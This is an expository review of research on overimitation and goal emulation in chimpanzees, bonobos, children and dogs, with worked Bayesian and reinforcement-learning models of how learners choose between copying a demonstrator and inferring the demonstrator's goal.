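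Tennie, Greve and colleagues (2010), in *Two-year-old children copy more reliably and more often than nonhuman great apes*, argue that the chimpanzees may not have imitated at all, because chimpanzees put sticks into holes without being shown how. A chimpanzee watching the opaque box needed to learn only that the stick goes in at the top and at the front. If so, the experiment shows that chimpanzees take causes into account when they learn *where* to act, and skip a place they can see is useless.

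The chimpanzees' handling of the bolt fits this account well. Most found a small gap behind it and slipped the stick through without removing the bolt. Only five ever took it out, and they did not consistently use the method they had seen. They also touched the middle of the bolt, which the demonstrator never did, as often as either end. So even at the opaque box, where they were supposedly imitating, many chimpanzees got the stick into the top hole but did not copy how the demonstrator got it there. Horner and Whiten see the shortcut as further evidence that chimpanzees notice which actions matter.

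The way the chimpanzees opened the door is better evidence for copying. Those that had seen the demonstrator lift the door did the same in a median of 96% of cases, while those that had seen the demonstrator slide it lifted it in a median of 33%. Someone who did not know the purpose of the experiment watched recordings of six of the chimpanzees and correctly identified which method each had seen. Learning where to act can't explain this difference, because the demonstrator used both methods on the same door.

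The chimpanzees tended to copy the demonstrated way of opening the door at both boxes, even though they skipped the useless step at the clear one. The two groups' medians for using the demonstrated method were 98% and 83% with the opaque box, and 63% and 73% with the clear box. The chimpanzees seem to have decided separately about different parts of the demonstration, so it is a little misleading to say that they switched from imitation to emulation.

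Even the door result does not show that chimpanzees copied body movements, because a lifted door moves differently from a sliding one, and they may have copied the door's movement instead. Clay and Tennie make this objection in *Is over-imitation a uniquely human phenomenon?* and also apply the location argument to the children's useless pokes. The children, however, matched the demonstration much more closely than the chimpanzees did. The median child who had seen the bolt pushed and the door lifted used those methods every time, while the median child who had seen the alternatives never used them.

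Tennie, Greve and colleagues also tested more broadly whether apes copy one of two methods, using several puzzle boxes with 36 great apes and 74 two-year-olds. The children copied on their first try. The apes showed some copying, but only when the researchers averaged across trials. The apes' result makes the door result at Ngamba believable, but also suggests such copying is weak and might not appear with a different box.

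Whiten's side can point to cases that location and object movement alone do not explain. Whiten and van de Waal describe a young chimpanzee that acted out nut-cracking while watching an older one do it, sometimes almost in time with it. The youngster had no nut or hammer, so it could not have been trying to reproduce the result. At least one chimpanzee was therefore attending to the movements themselves, though the chimpanzees at the opaque box may not have been.

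The opaque box gives little evidence of imitation if imitation means copying body movements. But if it means reproducing the demonstrator's method, including steps whose purpose the learner can't see, the chimpanzees' pokes into the top hole count, because they had no causal reason to make them. Both sides can accept that clear walls made the chimpanzees less likely to poke the top hole.

### Have later experiments found the same thing?

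Horner and Whiten claimed that apes skip a step when they can see it is useless, and that they copy it when they can't. Later work supports the first claim much better than the second.

According to Clay and Tennie, a 2010 study by Nielsen and Susianto found that captive orangutans, like the chimpanzees, did not overimitate. Clay and Tennie tested 46 bonobos at a sanctuary in the Democratic Republic of Congo. A person held a small wooden box, made two odd gestures and opened the box to reveal a piece of apple. For some bonobos, the person rubbed the box with the back of a hand and then rotated the hand in the air. For others, the person traced a cross on the lid and then around the groove where the box opened.

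After three demonstrations, each bonobo got an identical-looking box that did not open. The researchers hoped the animals would turn to the gestures once their own methods failed, but none did. They pounded, bit, kicked and shook the box, and ten handed it back to the experimenter. Among children aged three to five, 42 of the 53 who saw the gestures copied at least one, and none of the 19 who saw no gestures produced any.

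Clay and Tennie's sample was much larger than Horner and Whiten's, and their result was very clear. But they did not repeat Horner and Whiten's comparison, because they did not vary whether the bonobos could see how the box worked. They also demonstrated gestures that moved no objects, whereas the chimpanzees had seen a familiar kind of tool use. Bonobos that ignore such gestures might still copy someone putting a stick into a hole.

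The wooden box raises some doubt about how far the second claim extends. The bonobos could not see inside it and their own methods were failing, so they had some reason to copy the demonstrator. Waving a hand beside a box is obviously useless, but rubbing or tracing the lid might conceivably have released something. If apes generally copied actions they could not explain, a few of the 46 might have tried it.

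Orangutans also failed to learn from demonstrations with hidden effects when Call and Tomasello tested them in 1995 with a lever on an opaque box. Horner and Whiten suggest the lever movements were too small or too similar for the apes to tell apart, but do not rule out a difference between species.

No repeat of the full comparison in chimpanzees has settled whether they copy more when they cannot see the causes. Clay and Tennie, writing more than a decade after the original experiment, cite the orangutan study as replicating the absence of overimitation, but mention no new test of chimpanzees with clear and opaque boxes. The finding therefore still rests mainly on the six chimpanzees that were given the opaque box first. Horner and Whiten thought it might also apply in the wild. Young chimpanzees can watch the tool at work when they learn to crack nuts, but not when they learn to fish for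 termites, because the tool disappears into the mound, so they might learn the two skills differently.

*Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* makes the first claim broadly, saying that chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans drop any action they identify as irrelevant. This covers only actions that the animal itself recognises as irrelevant. *Would dogs copy irrelevant actions from their human caregiver?* points out that a step may be obviously useless to an experimenter but not to the animal, and that clear walls may not be enough to show the animal that it is useless. They may have been enough for chimpanzees, which are skilled with tools, especially with a solid platform separating the two parts of the box. An animal with less experience of tools might copy the step at a clear box simply because it didn't understand what it saw.

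Chimpanzees do sometimes copy useless behaviour. Van Leeuwen et al. (2025) report that sanctuary chimpanzees picked up habits with no practical purpose from one another, such as putting grass in their ears. An analysis of how these habits spread through the group gave strong evidence of social learning. The chimpanzees had no food to gain and no quicker method to prefer, which may be why they copied these habits but not the useless steps with the clear box.

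## Why children copy unnecessary steps

The children at Horner and Whiten's clear box kept poking into a hole that visibly led nowhere. *The direct perception hypothesis* mentions an even more persistent three-year-old, who twisted a useless pin 161 times after a demonstration. *'Over-imitation'*, Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues' review of 54 studies published between 2005 and 2018, counts copying as overimitation only if the child could have seen that the step was unnecessary. By that definition, children who copied everything at the opaque box were not overimitating.

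Researchers have proposed four main explanations for overimitation, and each predicts something different:

- Children misread useless steps as causes. They should then copy them even when they are alone, in a hurry or under instructions to leave them out, unless the step could not possibly have worked.
- Children treat the steps as a rule about how the thing is done. They should copy steps they know to be useless, and object when someone else skips them.
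- Children want to affiliate with the demonstrator. Their copying should depend on who the demonstrator is and whether that person is there to see it.
- Children copy everything first and prune later, because a deliberate adult probably had a reason. They should copy a lot at first, even from strangers, and less as they gain experience.

### Warnings that don't work

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, coined the term "overimitation" and argued that children do it because they misread causes. They first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot useless steps. An experimenter took toy dinosaurs out of familiar see-through containers, adding unnecessary actions. In one case, he tapped a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid. The children said which actions he "had to do" and which were "silly", and he praised them for identifying the silly ones.

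He then brought in an unfamiliar object, also largely transparent, and took a toy turtle out of it using both useful and useless actions. He told the child to get the turtle out "however you want" and left the room. These children performed the useless actions far more often than 62 others who had the same training but saw no demonstration. For the three objects in the study, the odds of using the useless mechanism were about 147, 22 and 5 times as high after a demonstration. (A rise from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds by 81, so odds ratios can sound more dramatic than percentages.) Children who had done best in training copied the useless actions as often as the rest.

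The experimenter tested whether the children were copying only to please him. He told each child that the study was over and handed out a prize. An assistant then carried the objects back in, supposedly for the next child, and the experimenter pretended to worry that she had forgotten to put the turtles inside. He asked the child to check while he rushed to get ready. Copying did not fall significantly with two of the objects. It fell sharply with the third, but children still used its useless mechanism about four times as often as children who had seen no demonstration.

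The researchers also warned a new group of 29 children that the experimenter might do something "silly and extra", and told them to do only what they had to. These children copied about as often as children who were not warned. However, each child used only one of two objects, and about 15 children per object is too few to rule out a modest benefit from the warning.

Lyons and colleagues concluded that children automatically take a deliberate adult's actions to be causally necessary. If so, children should stop copying a step when it could not have had any effect. The researchers tested this with an object in two halves. The experimenter performed a useless action on one half and took a toy turtle from the other. For some children the halves were joined by a connector, and for others they were separated by a gap. With the gap, the action could have helped only by acting at a distance, and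 even three-month-old babies are surprised when objects seem to do that.

Children copied much less when there was a gap, and not significantly more than children who had seen no demonstration. This is the best evidence for causal misreading, because children who copied out of politeness or habit would have had the same reason to copy in both groups. But only 29 children took part, and the difference was barely statistically significant.

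The children did not copy every detail, either. One object contained a metal basket that the experimenter turned unnecessarily, sometimes by an awkward handle near the middle. Of the children who copied the turn after seeing him use that handle, 78% chose an easier grip. These children copied the basket's movement but not how he held it, which is close to object movement re-enactment.

Children may also misread causes when a demonstrator uses one tool for several steps, assuming that because the tool visibly works at one step, it is doing something at the others. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* notes that studies with high rates of overimitation have often used the same tool for useful and useless steps, as Horner and Whiten did with their stick. An earlier experiment that used a different tool for each step found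 less copying.

### Copying steps they know are useless

Children sometimes copy steps that they know are useless, so mistaken beliefs about what causes the outcome cannot explain all overimitation. Hoehl and colleagues describe a study by Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton of five- to eight-year-olds, which used very simple, familiar objects. Children who copied a useless action were more likely to call it silly afterwards. If they had mistaken the action for a cause, they should have been less likely to call it silly.

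In another experiment, adults performed the useless actions after achieving the goal, when the actions could no longer help, and children still often copied them. A different team asked five-year-olds what they planned to do. Many said they would perform a useless step but could not say why, although they could easily explain the useful one. These answers are weaker evidence, since children may have causal beliefs they can't put into words.

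These findings fit the idea that children see the unnecessary step as a rule. In Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy's (2015) description of this account, children understand that the step has no causal role, but in some circumstances they see it as an essential part of a larger conventional activity. For example, if the game is "tap the box, then open it", someone who only opens the box isn't playing properly.

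Children object when a puppet skips a useless step, and may say that the puppet is doing it wrong. They protest more when an adult has presented the actions as a conventional activity rather than as a way to get something done. A child who thought the step was necessary might also object, expecting the puppet to fail, but some children keep protesting after the puppet has succeeded. A wish to affiliate with the adult doesn't easily explain these protests, because a child can copy the adult without making the puppet do the same.

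The rule account's predictions sometimes fail. In *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*, Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz (2025) expected children to copy a useless action more if two people coordinated to perform it, because coordination might make it look more like a social norm. But the 101 children they tested, aged three to six, copied the action at similar rates whether one person or two demonstrated it.

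The best evidence for affiliation comes from an experiment by Nielsen and Blank with four- and five-year-olds. The children watched one adult open a container with useless steps and another open it without them. Then one of the adults left. Children tended to perform the useless steps if the adult who had used them stayed, and to omit them if that adult had left. All the children had seen the container open without the extra steps, so they all had the same evidence that those steps were unnecessary.

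If overimitation depends on social motivation, autistic children might be expected to do less of it. Some studies have found that they do, but others have found no difference from comparison groups.

Children also copy when nobody they know is watching. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, children and adults copied a stranger's useless actions on a puzzle box without knowing that they were in an experiment. The stranger did not teach or interact with them, so it is unclear whom they would have been trying to please. Hoehl and colleagues reply that people may want to conform even when they are alone. That may be true, but it makes the affiliation account harder to test, because copying without an audience would no longer be evidence against it.

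Researchers also disagree about whether children keep copying useless steps once the experiment seems to be over. The turtle study suggests that they can't help it. But when McGuigan and Robertson tested children of about the same age, most copied the useless steps during the experiment, then switched to the efficient method once they heard that it had ended. This suggests that many children copy these steps because they are in an experiment.

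Children may first copy without much thought and consider the social situation only when they know they have a choice, which would reconcile some of these results. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* found that children copied helpful and antisocial demonstrators equally at first. Once they knew of more than one solution, they preferred to copy the helpful demonstrator.

An earlier experiment with five-year-olds fits this pattern. The children learned a long routine for getting a token, watched a second adult get one in fewer steps, and then took a turn alone. If the second adult had played with them beforehand and spoken to them during the demonstration, they readily switched to the shorter method. If the second adult was a stranger who ignored them, children who had learned the routine from a friendly adult kept performing it. They had seen that the extra steps were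 unnecessary, so a mistaken belief that they were needed does not explain why the children continued.

### Copying first and pruning later

Copying everything may be a sensible rule of thumb for a child surrounded by unfamiliar tools and customs. Most deliberate actions have some purpose, an unnecessary tap on a box takes little effort, and leaving out a necessary step could mean failure. Copying also saves the child from having to work out what the adult was thinking. This habit usually works, but it leads children to copy useless actions when experimenters perform them deliberately.

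*Social Learning in the Real-World* interprets its results as consistent with this kind of blanket copying, in adults as well as children. If people follow this rule of thumb, they should also drop the useless steps later, but Hoehl and colleagues point out that few studies have given participants more than a couple of tries.

In *Face-to-face learning enhances the social transmission of information*, Ransom, LaGrant and colleagues (2022) gave 57 young adults and 36 children aged four to six three tries at an opaque puzzle box. The demonstrator performed 12 necessary actions and 14 unnecessary ones, such as tapping a bolt on the box three times. The box had four layers, and its parts could come off in more than one order. Participants followed the demonstrator's order for 80% of the layers on their first try and 70% on their third. This measure covers only the order of necessary steps, so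 the decline is little evidence that participants were dropping the unnecessary ones.

Experience before a demonstration can make more difference. Five-year-olds who had first explored a box themselves were later less likely to copy useless steps than children who had first watched a puppet solve it. In another study, children who first learned an efficient method performed useless actions no more often after a second demonstration than children who had seen none. Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees likewise added few useless steps after they had learned to use the clear box. But some children who know an object well still copy useless steps.

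Overimitation usually increases with age, but it would decrease if children did it only because they understood little about causes. With transparent boxes like Horner and Whiten's, children just under two copied almost no useless actions, preschoolers copied far more, and adults copied nearly all of them.

Researchers disagree about the early part of this trend. Speidel (2021) cites an experiment with video demonstrations in which five-year-olds overimitated, while three-year-olds more often copied only the useful steps. Speidel suggests that memory may limit how much young children copy. Lyons and colleagues, who used live demonstrations, found no difference between three-year-olds and older preschoolers.

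The adults in Ransom and colleagues' study also copied more faithfully than the children, who were more likely to find a new order for opening the box. The adults were university students earning course credit, and the experimenters had told them to watch carefully because they would have to open the box later. They may have concluded that they were supposed to copy accurately.

The trend can reverse when the task is familiar. When an adult added irrelevant actions to a familiar task such as making a sandwich, five-year-olds copied fewer of them than three-year-olds did. The researchers suggest that the younger children had trouble organising the sequence around its goal. They may have performed the extra actions because they lost track of what they were doing rather than because they had decided to copy.

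### Different cultures

Most of this research comes from Western countries. The cross-cultural studies that Hoehl and colleagues reviewed all found some overimitation, including among children in Bushman communities in South Africa and Aboriginal communities in Australia. But the amount and the age at which it begins vary.

Berl and Hewlett found almost no overimitation among Aka hunter-gatherer children aged four to seven in the Central African Republic. These children copied useless actions about as much as Western two-year-olds. Children from the Ngandu, another Congo Basin group in the same study, copied much more. Aka adults, however, overimitated about as much as Western adults.

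The findings on Aka children are a problem for any theory that makes overimitation an automatic part of early childhood. If young children everywhere assumed that an adult's deliberate actions were necessary, the Aka children should have copied the unnecessary steps too. Hewlett and collaborators suggest that the difference may come from how children are raised and how egalitarian their society is. This explanation would fit the rule and affiliation accounts better, since children could learn how much adults expect them to conform.

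A comparison of children in Vanuatu, a Pacific island country, and the United States gives this idea some support. Both groups copied a great deal when an adult presented the actions as a convention. When the adult presented them as a practical task, children in Vanuatu copied more than American children. In a separate study, parents in Vanuatu were more likely than American parents to see conformity as a sign of intelligence and good behaviour. Neither study shows that parents' attitudes caused the difference in copying.

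### Inferring which steps matter

Even infants do not copy everything. Gergely, Bekkering and Király used the term *rational imitation* for their finding that infants who saw an adult switch on a light with her head were less likely to copy her method if she had needed her hands to hold a blanket. If her hands were free, she may have had some other reason for using her head that the infants couldn't see.

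The head touch is a strange way to switch on a light, but it works, so copying it is not strictly overimitation. The results also do not divide neatly into imitation and emulation. Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues note in *Children’s Imitation of Causal Action Sequences* that infants used both their heads and their hands, and only the proportions changed with the situation.

*The functions of imitative behaviour in humans* reports an objection by Heyes that selective imitation in general might have a simpler explanation in ordinary processes such as attention. Here, the blanket might have distracted the infants from the woman's head, so they would not have needed to reason about why she used her head.

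In a follow-up, Király, Csibra and Gergely found that 14-month-olds were more likely to copy the head touch if the adult communicated with them than if they just happened to see it. The adult's distance from the infants also differed, so communication may not have been the only cause. Gellén and Buttelmann later found that 14-month-olds copied actions the demonstrator chose freely but not those that circumstances forced on her, and that this selectivity disappeared during the second year. Older toddlers copied both kinds of action and tended to look at the demonstrator as they did so, perhaps to check that she had noticed.

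Preschoolers, too, leave out useless steps if the demonstrator marks them as accidental. This rules out the simplest kind of blind copying but does not help much in choosing between the other explanations, because a mistake is unlikely to be a necessary cause, a rule of the game or a step the person had a reason for.

Repeated demonstrations can also show which steps matter. Suppose a toy plays music after someone knocks on it, stretches it and rolls it. It plays again after someone shakes it, stretches it and rolls it. Buchsbaum and colleagues assume that a learner considers each full sequence and each shorter ending of it as a possible cause. That gives four candidates:

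- knock, stretch, roll
- shake, stretch, roll
- stretch, roll
- roll

More than one of these might work, so the learner has to consider combinations. There are 15, and the two demonstrations rule out only two of them. The knocking sequence can't be the only cause, and neither can the shaking sequence, because either one alone would leave one of the musical results unexplained.

If the learner starts by treating all combinations as equally likely, the remaining 13 stay equally likely. Suppose the learner picks one of them at random, then picks at random among the sequences that would work if it were true. The learner will choose "stretch, roll" with probability 3.75/13, or about 29%, "roll" alone with the same probability, and each full sequence with probability 2.75/13, or about 21%. The learner now favours the shorter sequences, even though nobody has demonstrated either of them on its own.

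Buchsbaum and colleagues found that the model fitted children's behaviour better with the added assumptions that effects have few causes and that adults rarely waste actions. Under those assumptions, "stretch, roll" becomes the most probable cause, at 34%, because it is the longest sequence that appears in both demonstrations. "Roll" alone falls to 9%. If the toy had stayed silent after the second sequence, the learner would have to conclude that only the full knocking sequence works.

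The researchers tested the idea with 81 children, whose average age was about four and a half. An experimenter said she did not know how a toy worked, then tried five sequences of three actions, twice each. In one group, only one sequence produced music, and it did so both times. In a second group, the toy played only after sequences that ended with the same two actions. In a third, it played after all five sequences, which shared only their last action.

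Another 27 children saw the same sequences and results as the second group, but their experimenter said she knew how the toy worked and would show them. The table shows how many children in each group tried each kind of sequence first.

| What the children saw | All three steps | Last two steps | Last step only | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sequence worked | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Sequences with the same last two steps worked | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
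| All sequences worked | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| Same last two steps, shown by a teacher | 14 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

Seven children in the second group used a two-step sequence they had never seen on its own. A child who automatically treated all of an adult's successful actions as necessary would not have done this. But ten children still copied all three steps, so evidence that a step is unnecessary does not always stop children from copying it.

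The teacher's actions carry extra information because she chose them to be helpful. The model expresses this by adding a term for how likely the demonstrator would be to choose those actions if a particular explanation were true:

P(cause | actions, result) ∝ P(result | actions, cause) × P(actions | cause) × P(cause)

If the demonstrator is trying things at random, the middle term on the right is the same for every possible cause, so it doesn't affect which cause the learner infers. But a teacher who knew that two steps were enough would probably have shown only two. If she always performs three, the learner has reason to think all three matter. This may be why none of the children who watched the teacher tried the two-step sequence.

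This reasoning could explain some overimitation without assuming that children are confused. In most earlier studies, children saw a single demonstration, so they could not compare sequences, and the adult usually seemed to know what to do. The turtle study is harder to explain this way, because the transparent objects gave children other evidence that the steps were useless, and the training had already shown them that the experimenter did unnecessary things.

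### Dogs that already knew the task

Dogs sometimes copy their owners' useless actions too. In *Dogs with prior experience of a task still overimitate their caregiver*, Mackie and Huber (2024) tested whether dogs do this because they misunderstand the task. Each owner crouched on all fours, stepped into an open box, pushed the lid off a bucket with their nose to reveal a ball, and stepped into the box again. Only opening the bucket was necessary.

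Of the 81 dogs, 25 had practised opening the bucket and stepping into the boxes, so they could have learned that only the bucket gave them the ball. Another 28 had walked past the objects without using them. The remaining 28, the control group, had neither practice nor demonstrations. Each dog had four one-minute tries.

Practice changed when the dogs showed interest in the box but did not reduce their overall interest. The percentages below give the share of tries in which a dog at least approached the box while looking at it.

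| Dogs | Before getting the ball | After getting the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and practice | 47% | 30% |
| Demonstrations only | 59% | 18% |
| Neither | 36% | 7% |

A dog that already has the ball does not need the box to get it. Mackie and Huber conclude that the experienced dogs had a second, social goal of copying their owner. They also think the dogs without practice partly misunderstood the task, because those dogs were more likely to visit the box first. Interest in the box fell over the four tries, as expected if dogs first copy what they see and later drop the unnecessary steps.

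The evidence for a social goal is weaker than it looks. After getting the ball, experienced dogs stepped into the box in only 6 of 100 tries, and the rest of the score came from approaching or touching it. People had encouraged these dogs to step into the boxes during practice. The experiment had no group that received this encouragement but saw no demonstrations, so the encouragement may explain why the dogs went back to the box.

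### Problems with puzzle boxes

In *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation* (October 2026), Marin, Richert and Fong argue that methodological details like these make it hard to generalize about children. They note that the great majority of studies have used a puzzle box, usually with a prize inside. Many cultural practices have no such visible result. For example, Nahua children in Mexico help to prepare bread for the Day of the Dead, partly to welcome the spirits of their ancestors. An experiment about getting a toy turtle may not reveal much about how children learn such a ritual.

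They also criticise the usual yes-or-no scoring. Suppose an adult holds a stick with three fingers and taps a box three times. A child who grabs the stick in a fist and taps once would usually get the same score as a child who copies the grip and all three taps. Many studies ignore the order of the actions too. These details can matter a great deal in a bow or a prayer, even if they make no difference to opening a box.

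Experimenters may influence children without meaning to. Some play with a child before the demonstration, but papers rarely describe these interactions. When children ask what to do, one experimenter might say "do it however you want" and another "just give it a try". Children may also be unsure whether they can keep the prize, or whether they have to succeed to get it. Marin and colleagues offer a planning guide and a checklist to help researchers consider and report such details.

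The paper does not measure how much any of these problems has distorted the results. A cue that every child in an experiment receives cannot by itself explain a difference between groups. This makes the critique less serious for the comparisons between joined and separated halves, or between a teacher and someone who doesn't know the toy. It is more serious for comparisons between studies. Differences in what experimenters said or did might explain why children in the turtle study kept copying after the experiment had supposedly ended, while those in McGuigan and Robertson's study stopped. The critique also applies to comparisons between cultures, even within one study, because Aka and American children may interpret an unfamiliar adult with a puzzle box differently.

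## How a learner chooses between copying and inferring the goal

Puzzle-box experiments can show what a learner copied, but they reveal less about why the learner chose to copy. In *Representational Exchange in Human Social Learning*, Wu, Vélez and Cushman propose that people trade effort against flexibility. They argue that the ways of learning from others that take more computation also produce knowledge with more uses.

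Suppose a new employee watches a colleague drive to the office by back roads. Memorising the turns takes little thought, but the route is useless if a road closes or the employee moves house. With more effort, the employee could estimate how good the colleague thinks each road is, which would help them choose a second-best road. The employee could also infer that the colleague wants to avoid a toll and believes the motorway is jammed at eight. That takes more observation and some knowledge of the roads, but it would let the employee plan a route from anywhere.

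Psychologists had already found a similar trade-off in people learning alone. People can repeat actions that have been rewarded before, or they can use a causal model to plan, which takes more effort. In earlier experiments, people planned more when more money was at stake, but only in tasks where planning earned them more. Levy and colleagues tested whether stakes also affect how people learn from others.

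### A fishing game with a mentor

Levy and colleagues adapted their task and equations from *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning* (Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty, 2019). In their version, three boats catch three kinds of fish. Each boat usually catches one kind and occasionally another, and the learner knows the odds. Only one kind of fish earns points at any time, and which kind it is changes now and then without warning.

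Two of three boats are available each day, and which two can change from day to day. A mentor knows which fish is valuable and always picks the better of the two available boats. On some days the learner watches the mentor, and on others the learner picks a boat. If the mentor and the learner always had the same two boats, copying the mentor and inferring the mentor's goal would usually lead to the same choice.

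A learner who emulates the mentor's goal keeps track of how likely each fish is to be the valuable one. After the mentor picks a boat on day t, the learner updates these beliefs using Bayes' rule:

P_t(i) = L_t(i) × P′_t(i) ÷ Σ_j [L_t(j) × P′_t(j)]

Here P_t(i) is the learner's belief that fish i is valuable, and P′_t(i) is the same belief just before the mentor's choice. L_t(i) is the probability that the mentor would pick the boat it chose if fish i were valuable. The mentor never makes mistakes, so L_t(i) is 1 if the choice is consistent with fish i being valuable and 0 if it isn't. The sum runs over all three fish and makes the beliefs add up to 1.

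Before each new day, the learner allows for the possibility that the valuable fish has changed:

P′_t(i) = λ × P_{t−1}(i) + (1 − λ) × [1 − P_{t−1}(i)] ÷ 2

The learner thinks the valuable fish stays the same with probability λ. If it changes, the other two fish are equally likely to replace it.

The value of a boat is then the learner's estimate of its chance of catching the valuable fish:

Q_em(a) = Σ_i P(i) × T(i | a)

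T(i | a) is the chance that boat a catches fish i, and P(i) is the learner's current belief about that fish.

A learner who imitates doesn't need to think about fish. In the reinforcement-learning version of imitation, the mentor's choice raises the value of the chosen boat and lowers the value of the boat the mentor rejected:

Q_im(chosen) ← Q_im(chosen) + α × [1 − Q_im(chosen)]

Q_im(rejected) ← Q_im(rejected) + α × [−1 − Q_im(rejected)]

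The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much each observation changes the values. A simpler version, one-step imitation, gives a value of 1 to the boat the mentor most recently picked and 0 to the others.

Either strategy turns values into choices by the same rule, which makes the learner more likely, but not certain, to pick the boat with the higher value:

P(a) = exp(β × Q(a)) ÷ Σ_b exp(β × Q(b))

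The sum is over the two available boats. When β is 0, the learner picks at random, and as β rises, it picks the higher-valued boat more consistently.

Finally, a learner might use both strategies:

P(a) = ω × P_em(a) + (1 − ω) × P_im(a)

P_em(a) and P_im(a) are the probabilities of choosing boat a by emulation and by imitation, and ω is the weight on emulation. (In the maze simulations of Keßler and colleagues, ω was the weight on following the expert.)

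### Learning from a mentor's second-best choice

Levy and colleagues began each block of the game with a four-day sequence that distinguishes copying from inferring the goal. On the first and third days, the best boat was unavailable, so the mentor picked a boat with a 20% chance of catching the valuable fish over one with no chance. On the second day, the mentor picked the best boat, which had an 80% chance. On the fourth day, the learner had to choose between the 80% boat and the 20% boat.

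One layout that produces this sequence arranges the boats in a cycle:

| Boat | Fish 1 | Fish 2 | Fish 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| B | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 0% | 80% |

Suppose fish 1 is valuable, the learner starts with no idea which fish is valuable, and λ is 0.8. An emulator's beliefs then develop as follows. The first three rows show its beliefs after the mentor's choice, and the last row shows them just before the learner's own choice.

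| Day | Boats available | Mentor's choice | Fish 1 | Fish 2 | Fish 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B and C | C | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | A and B | A | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | B and C | C | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| 4 | A and C | none | 72% | 10% | 18% |

On day 1, the mentor's choice rules out fish 2, because boat B would have been better for catching it. On day 2, only someone who wanted fish 1 would choose A over B. On day 3, the learner becomes slightly less certain, because the mentor's choice of C could also mean that the valuable fish has changed to fish 3.

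On day 4, the emulator values the boats like this:

Q_em(A) = 0.8 × 0.722 + 0.2 × 0.100 ≈ 0.60

Q_em(C) = 0.2 × 0.722 + 0.8 × 0.178 ≈ 0.29

The emulator therefore prefers A, the better boat, while an imitator prefers C, because the mentor chose C twice and A once. If all values start at 0 and the learning rate is α, the imitator's value for C rises to 2α − α² and its value for A rises to α. The difference, α(1 − α), is positive for any learning rate between 0 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, C is worth 0.75 and A is worth 0.5. A one-step imitator also prefers C, because that was the mentor's latest choice.

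The mentor picked C twice only because A was unavailable. The imitation equations cannot account for this, so the imitator mistakes a second-best choice for a preference.

With β at 5, a learner who only emulates would pick boat A about 83% of the time, and one who only uses one-step imitation would pick it less than 1% of the time. A learner who mixes the two strategies, with a weight of 0.64 on emulation, picks it about 53% of the time.

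### When inferring the goal pays

Learners who infer the goal don't always earn more than those who copy. Levy and colleagues simulated learners that each used only one strategy, and varied how often the valuable fish changed and how predictable the boats' catches were. They ran 250 games of 150 days for each combination of settings.

Emulation had its greatest advantage over reinforcement-learning imitation when the valuable fish changed every five to ten days. When it rarely changed, the imitator had time to learn which boats were good, and both learners made the same choices. When it changed almost every day, the mentor's past choices helped neither learner much.

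The advantage also grew as the boats became more predictable. Knowing which fish is valuable helps more if one of the boats reliably catches it.

Emulation's advantage over one-step imitation, by contrast, was greatest when the valuable fish stayed the same, and shrank as changes became more frequent. A one-step imitator remembers only the mentor's last choice, so it gains less from a stable world. These results complicate the idea that copying suits stable worlds and emulation suits changing ones, because copying's success in a stable world depends on how much the copier remembers.

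In all of these simulations, only the goal changed. Each boat's odds of catching each fish stayed the same, and the emulator knew them from the start. A learner who didn't know what each boat catches would have to find out before emulation could be worthwhile.

### Tenfold rewards

Levy and colleagues recruited 300 people online and analysed the choices of 226. Most of those excluded had performed very poorly or kept failing questions about the rules. Each participant played eight blocks of 17 days. The valuable fish changed every six or seven days, a rate at which emulation had a clear advantage in the simulations. Half the blocks had an announced festival, during which valuable fish earned ten times as many points.

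On the diagnostic fourth day, participants picked the 80% boat 62% of the time on average, and the median participant picked it 75% of the time. A mixture of goal emulation and one-step imitation explained their choices best, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. The estimated weight on emulation was about 0.64. Levy and colleagues suggest that people mainly try to work out what the mentor wants, but sometimes just repeat the mentor's last choice because their attention lapses or they can't make sense of that choice.

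The tenfold reward had no detectable effect. The estimated weight on emulation was 0.64 in ordinary blocks and 0.63 in festival blocks, and people were no more likely to choose the 80% boat during a festival. Given the standard error, the odds of choosing it could have been about a quarter higher or lower during festivals, so a large effect is unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a small one.

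The stakes may not have mattered because inferring the goal was easy. Participants knew what each boat caught and had only three possible goals to consider, and people may infer simple desires without much effort. If emulation takes almost no effort, people have no reason to save it for when the stakes are high. Levy and colleagues suggest repeating the test with goals that are harder to infer or boats that are harder to understand.

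They also consider whether people weigh costs and benefits when they learn alone but not when they learn from others. They find this less plausible, but note that it fits somewhat with *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning* (Charpentier, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which found that reward size did not affect the balance between learning from experience and learning from others.

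The money may also have been too little to matter. The bonus for the whole game was at most $3.50. Each participant had almost 50 turns, about half of them during festivals, so even a festival fish was worth only about 15 cents.

### When people switch strategies

Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty proposed that people infer the goal when the inference gives a clear answer and copy when it doesn't.

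They tested 30 people in a brain scanner, then another 30 in a replication whose analyses they had registered in advance. The final version appeared in 2020 as *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation*. Participants watched a partner choose between slot machines that paid out green, red or blue tokens. Only one colour was worth money, and only the partner knew which. Participants saw the colour the partner won but not whether it was worth money, so they couldn't favour machines that had rewarded the partner.

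The researchers varied how often the valuable colour changed, either once or five times in a block of 30 trials, and how easy the machines were to tell apart. In the easier condition, each machine had a 75% chance of one colour, 20% of another and 5% of the third. In the harder condition, the chances were 50%, 30% and 20%.

Participants' choices showed signs of both strategies. The best of the models registered in advance adjusted the weight on emulation from trial to trial:

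ω = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(R_em − R_im + δ)))

R_em is the reliability of emulation, which is high when the inferred goal makes one machine clearly better than the others. R_im is the reliability of imitation, which is high when the partner's actions are predictable. Both range from roughly 0 to 1. The last term, δ, is a person's general bias towards emulation, or towards imitation if δ is negative.

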